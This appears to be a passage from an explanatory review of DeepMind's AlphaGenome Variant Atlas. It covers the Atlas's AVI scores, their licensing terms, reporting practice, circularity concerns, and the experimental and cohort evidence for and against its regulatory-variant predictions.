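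Shared scores also make studies easier to compare. If two groups run a model themselves, they may choose different settings and get different scores for the same variant. With the downloaded file, researchers using UK Biobank and All of Us can apply the same rule and combine their results. But the studies will also share any errors in the scores. If AVI gives a low score to an active variant, filters in both cohorts will remove it.

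The Atlas files use positions from GRCh38, the current standard version of the reference genome, so researchers with data mapped to an older version must convert their positions first. The Atlas's short insertions and deletions are limited to those already seen in UK Biobank, All of Us or gnomAD. A new cohort will contain others, which researchers would have to score through the API. The Atlas does not include large structural changes.

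### Who may use the scores

Google DeepMind made the Atlas free for non-commercial use and said commercial access through Google Cloud would follow "soon". It had not published a price when Constantin wrote about the release.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) bars companies from using the API, even for non-commercial research. University researchers may not use the API on a company's behalf, or share its predictions with a company except through a scientific publication, an open-source release or journalism. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) similarly limits use of the downloadable model and its output to non-commercial organisations. Both documents are older than the Atlas, so researchers should also check the terms that come with the files they download.

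Similar terms for the Atlas would matter in UK Biobank, where drug companies helped pay for the protein measurements and have access to the data. A university team could publish a list of high-scoring variants near a gene, but sending the same list privately to a company could break the terms. The team would also have to attach a notice of the restrictions to any predictions it published. UK Biobank requires researchers to return data they derive from the cohort so that others, including company researchers, can use it, so a team might need Google's permission before returning AVI-filtered sets.

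The terms could affect learned scores most, because they prohibit using the output to train models "for predicting the effects of genetic variants similar to AlphaGenome". Filters and fixed weights involve no training. A network like DeepRVAT's is trained and learns how variants affect genes, but it learns this from people's traits rather than from DNA sequence. The terms don't specify how similar to AlphaGenome a model must be for the rule to apply.

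Google can also start charging for the API with one month's notice. If it ends a researcher's access because of a breach, the researcher must delete all copies of the predictions.

### Recording which scores a study used

Researchers who report an AVI score need to say whether it is the raw score or the rank-based one, because the file contains both. *Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* gives an AVI score of 0.570 for a variant linked to bowel cancer and calls this "high predicted regulatory impact", without naming the scale. If 0.570 were a rank-based score, about 88% of all possible changes would score at least as high, so the predicted impact would be very low. It is probably a raw score, but readers can't tell from a raw score alone where the variant ranks.

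The paper does record that the analysis used version 0.9.0 of AlphaGenome's software. That is useful, but the software only requests the scores, which DeepMind could update without changing the software. The software had reached version 2.0.0 by the time Gayoso and colleagues released AlphaGenome 2 two months later. A future Atlas based on the new model would probably rank many rare variants differently.

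A cohort study should report the name and date of the score file, its checksum (a short code that changes if the file does), the scale and the cut-off. For each significant association, it should also list the variants in the set and their scores. Other researchers could then test the same variants in another cohort, even if DeepMind had since replaced the file.

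## What an association does and does not confirm about a prediction

In the protein analysis, Atlas-filtered sets gave stronger associations. This is good evidence that the filter kept a larger share of the variants that affect proteins, since a filter that chose variants at random would usually have weakened the associations. The stronger associations do not confirm that AlphaGenome's predictions about those variants are right, because a filter that kept the same variants for the wrong reasons would produce the same associations.

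### Right variants, wrong reasons

Suppose AlphaGenome predicts that a variant disrupts splicing in neurons. The variant lies at a position that has barely changed across mammals, which also raises its AVI score. The variant actually weakens an enhancer in the liver and lowers a blood protein by 1 SD, without affecting splicing. It still passes the filter and strengthens the association as much as it would have if the prediction had been correct.

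An association can raise confidence in a predicted mechanism by ruling out the possibility that the variant has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 high-scoring variants, 30 affect a protein through the mechanism AlphaGenome predicts, 10 affect it through another mechanism and 60 don't affect it. A variant picked at random has a 30% chance of acting as predicted. If a study then establishes that the variant affects the protein, the chance rises to 30 in 40, or 75%. But the odds of the predicted mechanism against the alternatives stay at 3 to 1, assuming both kinds of active variant have effects of similar size. Only an experiment whose result depends on which mechanism the variant acts through can change those odds.

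Part of any gain from AVI could come from conservation or population frequencies rather than from AlphaGenome. Switzerland Omics distinguishes three questions that a validation study might address: whether the scores rank known variants correctly, whether they improve genetic discovery, and whether a variant produces the predicted molecular change. The UK Biobank analyses address only the second.

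The same data could also test whether AlphaGenome correctly predicts the direction of an effect. For each associated set, researchers could compare AlphaGenome's predicted rise or fall in the gene's expression with the measured change in the protein. They would need a baseline, since 65% of the rare non-coding variants in the Exeter team's 2025 study lowered the protein. If the same held for the 177 Atlas associations, guessing a fall every time would be right for about 115 of them. AlphaGenome would have to get at least 128 right to beat that baseline by two standard errors.

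Predicted effect sizes would be harder to check. With about 18 carriers, as at PLA2G7, the measured effect is uncertain by nearly half a standard deviation in each direction, so researchers would have to compare predictions with measurements across many sets at once.

### Whether shared data make the result circular

DeepMind trained AVI on variant frequencies from version 4.1 of gnomAD. Version 4 includes exomes from more than 400,000 UK Biobank participants, about half of the people in it. Hawkes therefore tested the score partly on people whose DNA had influenced it.

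In most non-coding DNA, gnomAD's data do not overlap with UK Biobank's, because exome sequencing leaves those regions out and gnomAD's roughly 76,000 whole genomes come from other studies. AVI also does not take a variant's position or frequency as input, so it cannot memorise which variants UK Biobank participants carry.

Even a complete overlap would not create false associations, because DeepMind trained the score on frequencies and not on anyone's protein levels. To see why this matters, imagine shuffling the protein levels among the participants at random. Their genomes stay the same, and so do the gnomAD frequencies, the AVI scores and the filtered sets. Any real link between DNA and protein has gone. A valid test will now give a P value below 0.05 for 5% of sets, whichever sets the filter has chosen. In symbols, if *G* stands for everyone's genomes and α for the significance threshold,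 a valid test has

Pr(P ≤ α | *G*) = α for every possible *G*

The filter depends only on *G* and on outside information, so choosing sets with it leaves the error rate at α.

The argument would fail if protein levels had influenced the filter. That could happen if someone tried cut-offs of 0.5%, 1% and 5% and reported only the one that produced the most associations, or if DeepMind used the UK Biobank results to pick the six AVI models it kept from a larger number. Nothing published suggests either, but Switzerland Omics doesn't explain how DeepMind picked the six. Methods that learn from the trait itself, such as BayesRVAT, need more care. *BayesRVAT enhances rare-variant association testing through Bayesian aggregation of functional annotations* reports simulations run to check that the method's P values remained accurate.

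Circularity is a bigger concern for AVI's tests on ClinVar. Laboratories treat rarity in gnomAD as one piece of evidence when they classify a variant, and AVI learned to recognise the features of rare variants. The score and the classification may then agree partly because both reflect the same frequencies, which would exaggerate AVI's accuracy. Switzerland Omics notes that they can agree for this reason even if DeepMind removed every variant that appears in both the training data and the test. The UK Biobank analysis is a more independent test in this respect, because the level of a protein such as PLA2G7 in a blood sample is measured without reference to gnomAD.

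### How far the result extends

No group has reported repeating the protein analysis in another cohort. Most of the associations are unlikely to be due to chance, so a replication would mainly catch errors specific to the UK Biobank data, such as poor sequence coverage around a gene. Retesting the same variants would show whether the associations can be reproduced, but a much harder test of the score itself would use variants that none of the first 54,189 people carry. Once protein measurements from the rest of UK Biobank are available, researchers could select such variants with scores of 20 or more in the regions Hawkes found, then check whether their carriers also have unusual protein levels.

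Most of the participants have European ancestry. Among a thousand people of another ancestry, variants as rare as the four at PLA2G7 would have 0.3 carriers on average. AlphaGenome doesn't use ancestry as an input, and cells use the same transcription factors in every population, so a real effect should usually appear in other populations too. It might not if a nearby variant that is common in only one population changes the outcome. A greater limitation is that the analysis barely tested variants found only in other populations.

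The Exeter team co-authored the Atlas manuscript. This matters more for the 22% figure, because the team chose the baseline and filters behind it, than for any single association, which had to pass a strict threshold. An independent group could vary the baseline and filters to see how much the figure changes.

The protein analysis also used only blood, while Atlas predictions cover hundreds of cell types and tissues. For many of these, such as those in the brain, the associations provide little or no evidence for or against the predictions.

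The analysis also doesn't measure how many active variants the filter removed. A filter that keeps 1% of all variants and 30% of the active ones would triple the z-score of a burden test, even though it discarded 70% of the active variants. Researchers could estimate the loss from the 604 single-variant associations in the 2025 study, which the team found without AVI. If 300 of those variants scored 20 or more, the filter would keep about half of the variants whose effects are large enough to detect individually. The true share would probably be somewhat higher, because some of the 604 may be inactive variants near the responsible one.

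### Direct measurements

Experiments can test a prediction more directly by changing the DNA and measuring the effect. The Atlas manuscript includes such an experiment on DNM1, the gene from the epilepsy case. Researchers tested 796 variants across 265 letters of the gene in five cell lines and measured how often the cells used the alternative splice site. Those 265 letters have only 795 possible single-letter changes, so the researchers must have tested nearly all of them.

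The researchers compared several predictors by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of a predictor's selected variants that alter splicing. Recall is the share of all splicing-altering variants that the predictor selects. A looser cut-off usually raises recall and lowers precision, and the AUPRC summarises this trade-off over all cut-offs as a number no higher than 1.

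| Predictor | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| AlphaGenome's combined splicing score | 0.943 |
| Splicing part of the AVI score | 0.943 |
| SpliceAI | 0.940 |
| Pangolin, another splicing model | 0.939 |

All four predictors did very well, and a gap of 0.003 at one site is too small to show that AlphaGenome is better than SpliceAI. The Exeter team was already using SpliceAI to build sets in 2025. If DNM1 is typical, the Atlas had least to add on splicing, and most of the 22% would have to come from elsewhere or from how AVI combines evidence.

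The AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would have been the same if AlphaGenome had predicted twice as large a change for every variant. The experiment is strong evidence that AlphaGenome can identify which letters matter for splicing at this site, but the AUPRC doesn't test whether the predicted changes were the right size. The site wasn't chosen at random, since AVI had already led researchers to a disease variant there. Google DeepMind says the experiments found nearby variants with similar effects, which makes it less likely that the original prediction was right by chance.

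The manuscript also compares AVI with ten saturation genome editing screens that DeepMind had kept out of training. In these screens, researchers introduce nearly every possible change into part of a gene in living cells, then usually measure which edited cells survive. AVI's scores had the highest rank correlation with the measured effects in eight of the ten. But such screens mostly cover coding DNA and the adjacent splice sites, where AVI can use AlphaMissense and the protein-disruption flags, so the result is only weak evidence about AVI's accuracy in promoters and enhancers.

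The researchers also used ChIP-nexus, a high-resolution method, to map where three transcription factors attach to DNA. They found the proteins at places where the Atlas lists a matching motif, and some of these sites were specific to one cell type. This supports the motif catalogue, but it doesn't test what happens when a variant changes a letter in a motif.

### Promoters, enhancers and distance

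Reporter assays test variants closer to those Hawkes studied. Researchers insert thousands of short DNA sequences into cells, each attached to a gene whose activity they can measure, and compare versions that differ by one letter. In *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data*, a February 2026 Genomics x AI blog post, Alan Murphy, Alejandra Durán and Peter Koo tested AlphaGenome on CAGI5, a standard collection of measurements for thousands of regulatory variants.

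In these tests, AlphaGenome's accuracy depended on the length of DNA over which predicted accessibility was added up. The usual procedure uses the central 501 letters. Using 384 letters instead, to match the length of the DNA in the assay, improved the predictions by 25%. Training a small model with reporter data on top of only the part of AlphaGenome that detects short patterns improved the results by about another 10%. Retraining the whole network worked less well because it fitted the peculiarities of the reporter data too closely.

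The model evidently had useful information about these variants that the standard scoring procedure missed. Researchers can change the window if they run AlphaGenome themselves, but not if they download AVI scores, so the Atlas filter may be weaker than the same model would allow. However, the best window for a short piece of DNA in a reporter assay may not be the best one for a chromosome.

Reporter assays can't test distant enhancers, because the inserted DNA is too short to include both the enhancer and its gene. To test these, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* used experiments in which researchers silenced whole enhancers with CRISPR and recorded which genes became less active. AlphaGenome was better than Borzoi, an earlier model, at identifying the affected genes, especially when the enhancer was more than 10,000 letters from the start of the gene. It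 also came within 1% of a model trained specifically for this task on the same kind of cells. Both AlphaGenome and Borzoi still underestimated the effects of very distant enhancers.

The associations from a filtered analysis would therefore be biased towards variants close to genes, and nobody could detect the error from the associations alone.

Every kind of evidence has similar gaps. *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions* describes the weaknesses of CRISPR experiments and association data, and Gayoso and colleagues discuss those of reporter assays and genome editing. The table combines the points from both.

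| Evidence | What it can test | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Associations with traits in a cohort | Whether natural variation in a region matters in people | Uncertain variant, target gene and cell type |
| Associations with gene expression in tissue samples | Changes in expression in many tissues | Mixed cell types; small effects are hard to detect; uncertain variant |
| Reporter assays | Direction and size of the effect for thousands of single-letter changes | The DNA is outside its normal place in the genome |
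| Silencing enhancers with CRISPR | Which genes an enhancer affects in a given cell type | Few cell types; can miss effects below about 25%; direct and indirect effects look alike |
| Editing letters in the genome itself | The exact change in its normal surroundings | Practical at only a limited number of places, and in cells that are easy to work with |

A regulatory prediction is most convincing when methods with different weaknesses agree. For PLA2G7, an association in people and an editing experiment in macrophages would together supply most of the missing evidence. The association shows that the variants matter in the body, and the experiment would identify which DNA letter is responsible.

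### Outside assessments

In *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome*, a short article in *Cell Research*, Murphy, Nagai and Koo (2026) list several remaining limitations of the model. These include variants more complicated than a single-letter change, the combined effect of many variants in one person's genome, and the lack of rigorous tests against experiments on distant regulatory DNA. They also point out that the model's information about cell types comes entirely from the cells in its training data.

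The same three researchers and Kaeli Rizzo reviewed the wider field in *Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026). Models like AlphaGenome perform well on parts of the genome that developers keep out of training, but the review found that their accuracy on genetic variants and in new kinds of cell "remains inconsistent". To predict measurements along an unfamiliar stretch of DNA, a model mainly has to recognise promoters, exons and other large features, whereas predicting a variant's effect requires comparing two sequences that differ by one letter in a million. A model could therefore be good at recognising promoters but poor at telling which of their letters matter.

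Press coverage of the Atlas contains little detailed criticism. In Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, Greg Findlay, a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute in London, said that "it looks like a great resource". The article says Findlay was not involved with the Atlas, though Google DeepMind's announcement thanks Findlay, among others, for support and feedback. The article also warns that the predictions are not always accurate. Google DeepMind states that AlphaGenome has not been validated or approved for clinical use.

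When the original AlphaGenome paper appeared in January 2026, one scientist told the Science Media Centre, a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, that the speed of progress would depend on sharing such models openly so that others could test and improve them. The Atlas partly meets that condition, since academic researchers can check its scores against their own experiments, but its non-commercial terms keep most companies from doing so.

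Switzerland Omics makes the most specific proposal. Researchers would choose variants that cover several predicted mechanisms and whose effects are still unknown, and record AlphaGenome's predictions before starting any experiment. They would then introduce the variants into suitable cells and compare the direction, size and cell type of the measured changes with the predictions. The author concedes that this is a lot to ask of an ordinary computational laboratory but considers it reasonable for DeepMind, the Broad Institute and their partners.

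The test would need a fair number of variants for each mechanism. If AlphaGenome predicted the right direction for 40 out of 50 promoter variants, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy would run from about 67% to 89%. Distant enhancers would need another 50 variants, because accuracy on promoters would be weak evidence of accuracy on distant enhancers. At that rate, four mechanisms would take 200 variants. That is fewer than the DNM1 experiment tested, but testing them would be much more work because they would be spread over many genes and cell types.

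### AlphaGenome 2 and cell types

DeepMind designed AlphaGenome 2 partly to distinguish related cell types better. The original model learned mostly from laboratory cell lines and from tissue samples, whose measurements are averages over several cell types. It can also predict only the fixed list of tracks in its training data.

With AlphaGenome 2, researchers supply a tissue, cell type or cell state along with the DNA sequence. This input adjusts the network's calculations from the earliest layers, so the same motif can affect predictions differently in different cells. DeepMind added 3,977 tracks from single-cell studies, then trained the model further on cells sampled from 107 million human profiles. AlphaGenome 2 can also infer the cell state from gene expression measurements. For example, a researcher with such data from macrophages during an infection could get predictions for that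 state without retraining the model.

Gayoso and colleagues tested the model on variants that probably cause differences in gene expression between people in particular cell types. At a cut-off where 90% of the selected variants were correct, AlphaGenome 2 found twice as many of these variants as earlier models did. The test variants are mostly common, because researchers identified them statistically from associations, which requires enough carriers. The result therefore doesn't show how well the model does on rare variants.

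The published scores cover 7 million variants, most of them common, so they also leave out most rare variants. To use AlphaGenome 2 in a rare-variant study, researchers would have to compute new scores, which is easy for the four variants at PLA2G7 but takes a lot of computation for hundreds of millions.

Better predictions for individual cell types would also let cohort studies test whether the differences the model predicts between cell types are real, which they have not done so far. Researchers could choose proteins that come mainly from one cell type and filter the variants near each protein's gene twice, once with predictions for that cell type and once with predictions for an unrelated one, keeping the same number of variants each time. Stronger associations with the matching cell type for most proteins would be evidence that the predicted differences are real. The test would need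 many proteins, because many variants affect a gene similarly wherever it is active and the two filters would often select the same variants.
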